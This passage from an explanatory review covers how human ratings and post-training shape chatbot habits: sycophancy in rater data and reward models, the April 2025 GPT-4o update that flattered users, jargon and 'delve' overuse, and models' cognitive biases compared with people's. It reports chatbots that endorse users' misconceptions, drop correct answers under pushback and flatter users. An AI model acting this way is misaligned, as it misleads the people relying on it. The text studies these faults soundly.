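Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third network failed to outplay the players it was trained on because their moves were less varied. In their view, a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, which a majority vote removes, whereas players rated 1500 more often make the same mistakes as each other. They found that the variety of moves in common positions fell as the rating cap rose. However, they could measure this only where the data contained more than 100 moves from the same position, which excludes most of the middle of the game. The measure also counts different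 good moves as variety, although a majority vote can correct only scattered errors.

Another possible explanation is that 1500 was the limit for a network of this size that can't see the board, since all three networks seem to have ended up at about the same strength. Training the same network on games by players rated up to 2000 would help to settle this. If it played well above 1500, its size could not have been what held the third network back.

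The choice of temperature can matter as much as the choice of data. A model trained on Lichess games can blunder about as often as people do when sampled at a temperature of 1, while at a temperature near 0, a model trained on the same kind of games can outplay every player whose games it learned from. The stronger play still has human faults. Maia always plays its most probable move, which is sometimes the same terrible blunder a person made. Zhang and colleagues likewise present their result as the removal of errors, not as evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

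## Tilts found in raters and in released chatbots

Chatbots have no public record comparable to the Lichess games, because companies rarely publish the ratings they train on. To show that ratings gave a chatbot a habit, researchers have to combine separate studies. They need evidence that raters favour the habit, that the reward model learned to score it highly, and that training on those scores made the chatbot show it more. Different parts of this evidence are missing for agreement, style and vocabulary.

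### Agreement in the ratings

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public helpfulness data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that crowdworkers in the same collection mildly preferred the more agreeable answer. Sharma's team had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or less assertive. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that a rater would choose an answer. The model predicted 71.3% of unseen choices correctly. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72%, so the features captured most of what a large model could learn from these ratings.

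Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of whether raters preferred it, though not always the best. Truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred. No feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%.

An answer can match a user's beliefs because the user is right, so this analysis doesn't show that raters reward false agreement. Sharma and colleagues tested that separately with 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception. They compared a convincing answer that endorsed the misconception with a bare correction and with a correction that included an explanation. The reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot from 2023, scored the endorsement above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction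 above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to choose the explained correction over the endorsement, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

The 95% figure probably overstates the reward for agreement, because the researchers selected each endorsement from 4,096 attempts, while the bare corrections gave no details. The crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions and had no internet access, so their wrong choices probably reflect a lack of knowledge more than a wish to hear agreement.

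Using the reward model's scores had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model, the selected answers repeated users' mistakes less often. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the chatbot increasingly repeated users' mistakes, and its feedback on an argument depended more on whether the user liked it. The chatbot was already somewhat sycophantic before this stage, so pre-training or supervised fine-tuning probably contributed too.

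Open models let researchers examine earlier training stages. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in 13 saved models from five families, including base models, models saved after supervised fine-tuning or preference training, and released versions. Base models rarely dropped an answer when the user objected to it, but every post-trained model did so to some extent. If the objection named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up high-confidence answers as often as low-confidence ones.

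A model can acquire the habit of backing down without training on ratings, since the habit was present after supervised fine-tuning. Ratings could still be an indirect source, because developers often fine-tune on answers written by existing models, which may have learned to back down during their own RLHF.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a released product is an update to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI offered in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. The company released the update over two days, starting on Thursday 24 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and that night its staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version,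 which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it mentioned users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the signals it ordinarily uses to shape its models. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), described the training in more detail. The update had added a reward based on these ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers.

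The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI had previously used thumbs data in some way other than as a separate reward, but the company did not explain this.

Adding one reward can reverse the effect of another. Suppose the main reward scores a correction 1 point above an agreeing answer, while the thumbs reward scores the agreeing answer 2 points above the correction. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and the thumbs reward 20%, the correction comes out 0.4 points ahead. If the main reward's share falls to 60%, the agreeing answer comes out 0.2 points ahead, and training pushes the chatbot towards agreement even though users' preferences haven't changed.

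Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This trial was unlikely to expose the problem, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, and the new reward had trained the chatbot to win that same kind of approval. Some expert testers said the behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive results with users. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block releases over behaviour problems.

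The episode shows that a round of post-training can make a released chatbot much more sycophantic, and that users may approve of the result in a short trial. The role of the thumbs data is an inference, because OpenAI had changed several things at once. Neither account compares versions trained with and without the new reward, or reports how often users rewarded agreement.

### Sycophancy in newer models

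The Meta study that measured agreement in the ratings also tested 14 chatbots, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent each model 3,298 messages designed to draw out agreement and counted how often it failed to challenge a claim that needed correction. The rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models near zero. Developers commonly train chatbots on preference ratings, so this range suggests that such training does not necessarily leave a chatbot very sycophantic, at least on tests of this kind. Companies have since released newer generations of most of these models.

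The models gave in more often when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, at an average rate of 34.2%, compared with 14.0% for users who seemed open to it. Human raters also had a stronger preference for validating answers when the user seemed unwilling. The chatbots may have learned this from raters, but they could also have learned it from pre-training text, since in ordinary conversation people avoid contradicting someone who is defensive.

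Some sycophancy arises only when the chatbot is in use. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the average rate of sycophancy by about 7 percentage points. The rate rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of someone else made little difference. OpenAI had also noticed cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse. Tests of a finished chatbot with its memory switched on therefore measure more than the effects of training.

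Unlike many other faults, sycophancy does not seem to be fading with time. The Russian journalist Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, described a Stanford study in November 2026 that retested 50 widely cited model behaviours. The researchers gave the original prompts to 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the behaviours had almost disappeared in the newer models, after an average of about 16 months. Three faults had grown stronger, including sycophancy.

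### Lists, length, jargon, flattery and vagueness

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) traced the same style preferences from training labels into reward models. It started with 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a public collection that combines several preference datasets. When only one of two answers was organised as a list, raters chose the list 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose that answer 54.4% of the time.

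The researchers then tested four reward models trained on Skywork, along with three commercial chatbots acting as judges. They used a language model to rewrite answers so that the two versions in each pair differed mainly in one feature. For example, a plain sentence about how exercise helps blood pressure became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers took the majority choice.

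The tested reward models preferred the list in 89.5% of pairs and the longer answer in 60.1%. The 89.5% can't be compared directly with the 65.5% in the labels, because if 65% of raters prefer lists, an accurate reward model scores the list somewhat higher in every otherwise equal pair and so prefers it 100% of the time. The human majorities in the test also chose lists about as often as the reward models did, so the study gives no sign that the models exaggerated people's liking for lists.

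For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs, compared with an average of 39.4% across all five features. Some of this disagreement comes from noise in the human votes. If 60% of people prefer one answer, most of a random group of three will prefer the other about 35% of the time. But noise alone would not make an accurate reward model disagree with the human majority more than half the time.

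To explain why a model trained on people's choices favors jargon more than people do, Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people notice a feature more when it is the only difference between two answers. In ordinary training pairs, it is mixed with other differences. If jargon tended to appear in answers that were better for other reasons, a reward model could learn to treat it as a sign of quality, much as the driving policy in an earlier example learned to brake when the brake light was on.

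People chose the flattering version of an answer about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often. But the two disagreed on 40.6% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if both had picked at random. The reward models therefore came close to people's overall rate but were not much better than chance at predicting which flattering answers people would choose. The chatbots acting as judges chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, so developers who replace human raters with such judges could introduce a much stronger preference for flattery than people have.

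Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with extra training examples. They took comparisons in which neither answer had a certain feature, such as heavy use of jargon, rewrote the losing answer to add it, and kept that answer labeled as the loser.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with human majorities |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
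| Flattery | +3.8 points |
| Lists | +4.7 points |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the models' scores on a standard test of reward models barely changed. But the correction increased disagreement on flattery and lists. The reward models had not preferred these features more often than people did, so training them to avoid the features overcorrected. Developers therefore need to measure what people prefer before treating a model's preference as a fault.

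Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a chatbot with these reward models, so the effect of the jargon and vagueness they measured on a chatbot's writing is still an inference. They do cite earlier work in which a preference for lists, emojis and similar formatting grew easily during training.

### Why chatbots say "delve"

The word "delves" appeared 0.21 times per million words in biomedical abstracts in 2020 and 14.38 times in 2024. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) identified 21 words, including "delves", "intricate" and "underscores", whose use had jumped for no obvious scientific reason. ChatGPT-3.5 also used these words more than human authors when it wrote abstracts for the same papers.

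Juzek and Ward found that the words were far less common in scientific abstracts, news and Wikipedia than in the chatbot's writing, so the chatbot was probably not just copying the frequencies in its training text. Some commentators had suggested that the words came from the English of raters in countries such as Nigeria, but Juzek and Ward found no variety of English in which the words were especially common. Their check could easily have missed a real difference, because most of the samples contained only about a million words, and even in biomedical abstracts "delve" appeared less than once per million words in 2020.

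A comparison of two Llama 2 models pointed to post-training as the cause. The base version predicted human abstracts slightly better than ChatGPT's, while the chat version predicted ChatGPT's much better. Other features of ChatGPT's style could also explain this, so Juzek and Ward asked people directly. They showed 201 participants in India pairs of abstracts about the same paper, one with several of the 21 words and one with none.

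In the 607 ratings of these pairs that remained after exclusions, participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the preference was not statistically significant (p = 0.174). When one abstract in a pair used "delve" in its first sentence, participants chose the other version about 58% of the time. They had no clear preference in the remaining pairs. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants had learned to associate "delve" with AI. Making ChatGPT include particular words may also have produced worse abstracts.

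Juzek and Ward improved the design in a second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025). This time they identified the words a model favours from its own output, by having the base and instruction-tuned versions of a three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model continue the same 9,853 abstracts. The tuned version used the verb "underscore" 125 times per million words, and the base version used it 4 times. The tuned version used 814 words significantly more than the base version did, and it used 813 of those significantly more than the human authors did.

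The tuned version then wrote hundreds of abstracts for each of 50 papers. Juzek and Ward chose 30 pairs of similar length from these, each with one abstract that used many of the favoured words and one that used few. They recruited 400 participants, 90% of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, and kept 4,039 ratings. Participants chose the abstract with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time, a small but statistically significant preference.

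This is the best evidence so far that raters like such words, but it leaves a lot unexplained. The researchers had removed every abstract containing one of the 21 words from the first study, so the result does not cover "delve". The adjective "nuanced" showed the largest increase between the two Llama versions, yet abstracts containing it won only 46.6% of the time. The preference is also very small. Under the RLHF formula, a 52.4% share of votes multiplies the odds of the favoured text by only 1.6 at β = 5, whereas "underscore" became 29 times as common. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because a text contains many words. Still, the gap suggests that real raters have stronger preferences, that training pressure was much higher, or that another part of post-training supplied some of the words. Nobody has yet trained a model on these ratings to see whether it begins to overuse the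 words.

### Who the raters are and how they work

If raters do favour such words, their age and location could explain why. Juzek and Ward note that rating workers tend to be young and that companies often recruit them in the Global South, whereas most complaints about "delve" have come from the Global North. Almost all of the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots appeared, so chatbots may be spreading younger people's usage sooner than it would have spread on its own.

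The other possibility is that the task produces the preference. A rater who is skimming an unfamiliar text may take a sophisticated word as a sign of good content. Even a few such ratings could produce the 52.4% share found in the 2025 study. This would happen if one rating in ten were rushed, and rushed raters chose the text with the showier words 74% of the time while careful raters had no preference. Juzek and Ward leave the question open. Researchers could settle it by showing the same pairs to people of different ages and countries, with and without a time limit.

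Raters' working conditions are hard to reproduce in a study. Juzek and Ward cite reports of raters who are underpaid, stressed and short of time, but they paid their own participants about $15 an hour. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid about the same, recruited in the United States and Britain, allowed each person at most three judgements per study and required a written reason for each choice. Their participants liked jargon less than did the people who labelled the training data. Having to give reasons may have made the participants more careful, but they were also different people judging different answers. None of these experiments observed the workers who rate answers for chatbot companies.

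The kind of judgement raters are asked for may also matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues broke down their results by the type of claim the user made. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the winning answer was more agreeable than the losing one, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| User's claim | Anthropic crowdworkers | Users of a model-comparison site | Annotators in five countries |
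|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 points | +19.6 points | +3.3 points |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

Much of the preference for agreement appears when the user's claim is valid. But when users of the comparison site made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, they were much more likely to choose the answer that validated them more. This fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about raters who wrote the prompt themselves, as these users had. The annotators in five countries, who were part of a project about diverse values, slightly preferred less agreeable answers to such claims. Here too, other differences between the collections could explain part of the gap.

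With an AI judge, researchers can change the instructions and keep everything else the same. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a Claude model write grading guidelines for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Their request did not mention sycophancy, but some of the guidelines still rewarded agreement. The guidelines for social harmony included an instruction to favour answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, the researchers then trained one copy of a small Llama model with guidelines that emphasised the value and another with guidelines that favoured its opposite.

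After 1,000 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time and the second group 36.9%, a gap of 3 percentage points, compared with 0.3 at step 10. The experiment shows the whole path from instructions to behaviour, but the effect is small and the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, the gaps went in both directions. Human raters may also follow written guidelines less literally than an AI judge does.

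Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that stressful or distressing work might also change which answers raters prefer. For example, someone who has spent the morning labelling violent content might choose an answer in the afternoon that they would otherwise have found too soothing. Rating chatbot answers could itself be stressful.

They point out that collecting more ratings would not necessarily remove such an effect. Errors caused by stress would tend to cancel out only if they went in random directions. Suppose strained raters choose the more soothing of two answers 70% of the time, other raters choose it 50% of the time, and a quarter of all ratings come from strained people. The soothing answer then wins 55% of the vote, whether a company collects a thousand ratings or a million. Checking whether raters agree would not reveal the problem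 either if they all work under the same conditions.

This is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk do not claim that stress has affected any particular chatbot. Most of the public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, with little from people who compare chatbot answers. A proper test would need records of what each rater had seen, how long they had worked and when they took breaks, which public preference datasets usually don't include. A company that keeps such records could check whether the same person's choices change over a shift or after a day of moderating harmful content.

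## Human biases in models, compared with human subjects

Psychologists have measured many ways in which people's choices are inconsistent or cost them money, and researchers now give AI models the tasks used in those studies. These comparisons quickly become outdated. The main ones mostly used models released between 2023 and 2025, and some of their findings may have faded in newer models, as many did in the Stanford retest.

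### Moral advice

Many people think causing harm by acting is worse than allowing the same harm by doing nothing, a tendency called omission bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, tested for it in four chatbots released in 2023 and 2024 (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1). In their first experiment, the chatbots and 285 people from a representative US sample answered 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to expose unethical practices, and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that in the dilemmas the chatbots favoured inaction more than people did, even when acting would have helped more people.

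The chatbots also tended to answer "no", whatever the question. Suppose someone in a meeting has a roommate who needs help. "Do you leave?" and "Do you stay?" describe the same choice, so a consistent adviser who says no to one must say yes to the other. A chatbot that says no to each question 70% of the time recommends leaving 30% of the time under the first wording and 70% under the second.

To separate this habit from omission bias, the researchers rewrote the dilemmas in logically equivalent ways and gave them to the chatbots and 474 new participants. The chatbots still showed both biases, while people's answers stayed fairly stable. The same happened with everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly.

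404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, on the Reddit dilemmas, the yes–no bias averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 in the chatbots. People chose to help others about half the time, whether helping required action, such as quitting a job, or only carrying on as before. The chatbots also chose to help about half the time when it required action, but they did so 99.25% of the time on average when it only required carrying on as before.

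The word "amplified" does not fully fit that last result. People show omission bias in many other studies, but the participants were close to neutral on these questions, so the chatbots were not exaggerating a bias the participants showed.

The researchers then compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, Meta's chatbot, and Centaur, which was trained on choices from psychology experiments. According to Dolan, only the chatbot showed strong omission and yes–no biases. Like GPT-3 in the decoy test, the base model may look unbiased only because it answers badly. Centaur is a better control because it had learned to answer as people do, and it didn't show the biases either. The biases therefore probably came from the training that made Llama a chatbot, unlike those that Itzhak and colleagues traced mainly to the base model. The comparison doesn't show which part of that training, such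 as demonstrations or ratings, was responsible.

Maier told Dolan that developers can't rely on people's ratings of answers to catch such biases. One reason may be that a rater normally sees only one wording of a dilemma. "No" can look like a sensible answer to each wording, and the contradiction appears only when someone compares the two answers.

Not every model prefers inaction. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* put the problem to two OpenAI models from 2024, 1,000 times each. GPT-4o advised pulling the lever 41.5% of the time and advised against it 30.7% of the time. In the remaining cases it evaded the question or refused to answer. The reasoning model o1-mini, which works through a problem before answering, advised pulling the lever 99.2% of the time. In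 a version where the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a footbridge, GPT-4o never advised pushing him, but o1-mini advised it 40.1% of the time. A finding about one chatbot may therefore not apply to another from the same company.

### Defaults, suggestions and highlights

A nudge is a way of presenting options, such as marking one as the default, that shifts people's choices without removing any option. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) tested 14 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on a game that people had played in an earlier study, and compared the two groups. Each model played roughly 300 to 340 games for each type of nudge.

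In the game, a player chooses one of several baskets of prizes. The player knows what each prize is worth but not how many of each a basket contains, and usually loses 2 points for each number they uncover. If prize A is worth 20 points and prize B is worth 10, a basket with seven of A and four of B is worth 180. A player who uncovered four numbers before choosing it would keep 172.

The default was the basket with the most prizes, counting every prize equally, so it was often a good choice. The suggested basket was random. Highlighting made it cheaper to uncover the numbers for one prize, which was useful only if that prize was worth a lot.

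| Choice | People | Models that followed the nudge significantly more |
|---|---|---|
| Took the default basket | 88% | 94–100% |
| Switched to a random basket suggested after a first choice | 25% | 42–77% |
| Looked first at a highlighted prize that was not the most valuable | 57% | 83–100% |

Without the default label, people chose that basket 51% of the time, and most models chose it about as often. The label raised the rate by 37 percentage points for people and by nearly 50 for several models. A few models were less affected by some nudges than people were. For example, o3 Mini accepted only 7% of the late suggestions.

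The choices of the strongest reasoning models, o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did not differ significantly from people's for any of these nudges. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 took the default 99% of the time, but with medium reasoning it took the default less often than people did. Its training was the same in both cases, so the strength of a bias can depend on how someone runs a model as well as on what it learned. The extra reasoning is expensive. Dolan (2026), in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, reports an estimate that robust agents could cost 30 to 100 times as much to run as standard ones.

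Sampling may explain part of the exaggeration. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), an earlier paper on eight of the models, used a temperature of 0.2. If every game were alike, a model that had learned to take the default 88% of the time would take it more than 99.9% of the time at that temperature. But temperature can't explain the response to random suggestions. People took 37% of the suggestions that came before their first choice. A model that had learned this rate would take under 7% of them at a temperature of 0.2, but the eight models took between 62% and 99%.

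Cherep and colleagues suspect that sycophancy learned from human feedback is one cause of the oversensitivity, but they did not test this. Showing the models examples of people's games made some models' searches more like people's, but did not remove the oversensitivity.

The default raised people's average score from 161 points to 175. Nearly all the models reached 175 to 179, so the final scores would not have revealed that many of them accepted whatever basket was labeled the default. With random suggestions, people still earned 171 to 174 points, but most models earned between 137 and 166.

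### Risky choices

Models can also come closer than people do to a standard of rational choice. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models, the newest from late 2025, with 360 people in the United States. The models and people chose between gambles from the same three pairs. The researchers varied the order of the gambles, whether they involved gains or losses, and whether the prompt gave the probabilities or a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes.

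For each version of a question, the researchers calculated how often people or a model chose a particular gamble. They then correlated these rates across versions. A correlation near 1 means that two groups' rates rose and fell together. The baseline was a hypothetical player who always picks the gamble with the higher average payoff.

Among the leading commercial models, the reasoning models GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with this player. Conversational models, which answer without long reasoning, had correlations below 0.5, and people had a correlation of 0.14. The human figure does not measure rationality in general, because the gambles resembled classic ones on which people are known to depart from choosing the highest average payoff. Neither kind of model chose much like people. The closest was Claude Haiku 4.5, whose choices had a correlation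 of 0.42 with people's.

The same study also found that conversational models reacted more strongly than people to the order of the gambles and to whether they involved gains or losses. Reasoning models hardly reacted to either.

The conversational models chose much more like people, and much less like the payoff maximiser, when they were given a list of past outcomes instead of stated probabilities. The same change made people choose more like the payoff maximiser. How human a model appears can therefore depend on the format a researcher uses.

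Ge and colleagues compared pairs of related open models and concluded that training for mathematical reasoning is the main difference between conversational and reasoning models. For instance, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like the conversational models, while the mathematical version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved like the reasoning models. When they compared saved copies from different stages of post-training, they found no systematic effect of preference training or of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, so they suggest that the split may arise in supervised fine-tuning. However, many of the reasoning versions also work through a problem at length before answering. To separate the effects of training and lengthy reasoning, researchers would have to test the same trained model with and without such reasoning, as Cherep and colleagues did with GPT-5.

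It is also unclear whether the reasoning models lack a human bias or are just more consistent. The researchers fitted a four-parameter version of prospect theory, a standard account of how people choose between gambles. In one fit, people and GPT-5.1 had the same attitude to risk, 0.87 on a scale where 1 is neutral, and weighted probabilities almost identically. The main difference was that people's choices about losses were close to random. Another version of the theory fitted about as well, but put people's attitude to risk at 0.04, which indicates extreme caution.

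### Similar averages from different processes

Two groups can choose an option equally often for different reasons. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had 110 people and two 2024 models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, choose between the same two options 100 times in a row. The players weren't told the odds but saw what both options had paid after each round. In two of the games, one option always paid nothing and the other was risky.

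| Risky option | Average payoff | People chose it | Models chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win 1 point (90%) or lose 10 (10%) | −0.1 | 71% | 74–90% |
| Lose 1 point (90%) or win 10 (10%) | +0.1 | 28% | 14–49% |

People mostly took the bad gamble and avoided the good one, as if they gave the rare outcome too little weight. The models did the same, often more strongly, so these averages suggest the models shared or amplified a human bias.

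Choosing whatever paid more in the last round is a much simpler rule that gives the same result. In the first game, the risky option beats zero in 90% of rounds, so a player following this rule takes it 90% of the time without considering how likely the big loss is. GPT-4o mini took it exactly 90% of the time when each prompt included the full history, and 98% of its choices matched the rule. Across all four games, the rule matched 67% of people's choices and between 78% and 91% of the models' choices, depending on the model and how it received the history.

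The models differed from people more clearly in the order of their choices. After a 10-point loss, the models mostly avoided the risky option for one round, then went back to it. People's reaction was weakest three rounds after the loss and then grew again. A surprise also made people more likely to switch, even to the option that had just done badly. Among people who had played safe, 58% took the risky option right after seeing it lose 10 points, compared with 48% after seeing it win 1. The models showed neither pattern. A researcher could use the models to estimate how often people take such gambles, but not how people behave just after a large loss.

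In a more recent study, *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) found a similar mismatch in shopping. In a set of about 140,000 trials, they had 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. They compared the models' choices with published findings about people, and with a theory that explains those findings, rather than recruiting people to answer the same questions.

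According to the theory, the situation leads a shopper to see a product as a treat or as a practical purchase, and this changes how much quality and price matter. The shopper values each option at

value = α_Q × quality − α_P × price

where α_Q and α_P are the weights on quality and price. Suppose a fancy jam is 2 units better than a plain one and costs $3 more. With both weights at 1, the fancy jam comes out 1 point behind. If the shopper sees jam as a treat and the weights become 1.5 and 0.5, it comes out 1.5 points ahead. Raising its price by another dollar would then cost it only half a point instead of a whole one. The theory therefore predicts a change in what people choose and also in how strongly they respond to price and quality.

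As predicted, every model chose the expensive product more often when the prompt suggested a treat than when it suggested a practical purchase, on average more than twice as often. The second prediction was that the models would become less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. To test it, the researchers made small changes to the products' prices and quality and ran ten of the models again. Only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt showed both shifts, compared with the 25% expected if each sensitivity had risen or fallen at random.

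More reasoning did not reliably reduce the effect of context, and it made two of the four Qwen models tested more sensitive to it. This seems to conflict with the results from the gambles and the basket game. One untested explanation is that a model can calculate the payoffs in those tasks but can't calculate what good jam is worth.

Sun and colleagues also mention that a model may be using the context to infer what its user wants. If a shopper mentions having just earned a small reward, an assistant that picks the fancy jam may have understood the request correctly. A model choosing for someone else can be making a reasonable guess even when the same choice would count as a bias in a person choosing for themselves.

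### Copying a bias from the prompt

Yechiam and Tarabeih, whose currency experiment showed models copying a preference from the prompt, also studied loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. Its strength, λ, is the ratio of the loss's weight to the gain's. Someone with a λ of 2 would risk losing $6 on a coin toss only if they could win more than $12.

The researchers put a summary of a scientific review in the prompt, then asked GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, both from 2024, whether they would accept a series of coin tosses. Each model answered in 100 separate sessions per summary. One review put people's average λ at 1.96 and described loss aversion as a bias. With its summary in the prompt, GPT-4o's λ was 1.79 and Qwen's was 1.17. With the summary of a review that found no significant loss aversion, both models had a λ of about 1.04. With no summary in the prompt,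 GPT-4o's λ was 1.09.

In another test, the prompt described an invented experiment in which people were either loss averse or the opposite. The models copied the described behavior about as readily when the experiment supposedly had 43 participants as when it had 10,583.

These results do not show that either model learned loss aversion in training, because the prompt changed and the model's weights did not. In the test with the reviews, the prompt also told the models to use only the information provided, so they may partly have been following instructions. The result without a review is better evidence about training. GPT-4o's training data presumably included many accounts of loss aversion, yet the model showed very little of it when the prompt didn't mention it. Later training may have weakened the bias, or descriptions of a bias may have less effect in training data than in a prompt.

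### Memorised experiments and unstable wording

Famous psychology experiments appear in textbooks and on many web pages, often with both the usual human answer and the one experts consider correct. A model can repeat either answer from memory, and so may seem to share a bias or to be free of it. This is an obvious risk with the trolley problem and a smaller one with Horowitz and Plonsky's games, where chance decided the outcomes of each round.

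Ge and colleagues tried to reduce the risk of memorised answers by writing gambles that resembled the classic ones without repeating them. A model then can't recall the exact question, but it may still recognise the type. A stricter test changes the numbers so that the memorised answer becomes wrong. An 80% chance of $4,000 is worth $3,200 on average, so a payoff maximiser prefers it to a certain $3,000. If the certain sum rises to $3,300, a payoff maximiser switches to it, but a model that has only memorised "take the gamble" still chooses the gamble.

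Small changes in wording can also alter the results. In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 whom a self-driving car should save. Like people, the models generally put humans before pets and larger groups before smaller ones, but their preferences tended to be more uncompromising. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers to such questions. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements did not hold up.

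If a model favours whichever option comes first, its answers reflect that habit as well as its moral views, even when people are given the same question. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* kept the original wording, options and rating scale from human studies, which makes the comparison direct but does not remove this problem. Horowitz and Plonsky addressed it by varying the order of the options between players. Cheung and colleagues' finding is less open to this objection, because they set out to measure the effect of wording and measured it in people too.

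### Whether less bias means better decisions

Even an accurate measurement of bias does not show whether a model decides well. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, argue that many biases are shortcuts that serve people well in most situations. For example, patients tend to prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate, although the two rates are equivalent. A doctor may choose the hopeful wording because of the alternatives. If so, a patient who responds to that wording is using real information.

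They also argue that removing a bias is not neutral, because someone has to decide what the model should do instead. Ge and colleagues, for example, compare models with a player who maximises the average payoff. Such a player would turn down a certain $3,000 for an 80% chance of $4,000, which makes sense for someone who will face hundreds of such choices. But a person who needs $3,000 for rent would be right to take the sure money, so the more "rational" model would give that person worse advice.

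Dentella and colleagues extend their argument to biases found only in models, including the yes–no bias, but it is less convincing there. People disagree about how much risk to take, and a developer can't settle that for them, but hardly anyone wants advice about helping a roommate to depend on whether the question was phrased in terms of leaving or staying.

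## Whether models keep the variety of the population

A model can match the average answer in a population even when its individual answers don't resemble those of real people in it. Suppose a town asks its residents to rate a plan to close the main street to cars, from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour). A researcher then has a model answer the same question many times as a resident.

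| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 30% | 10% | 20% | 10% | 30% | 3 |
| Model | 0% | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0% | 3 |

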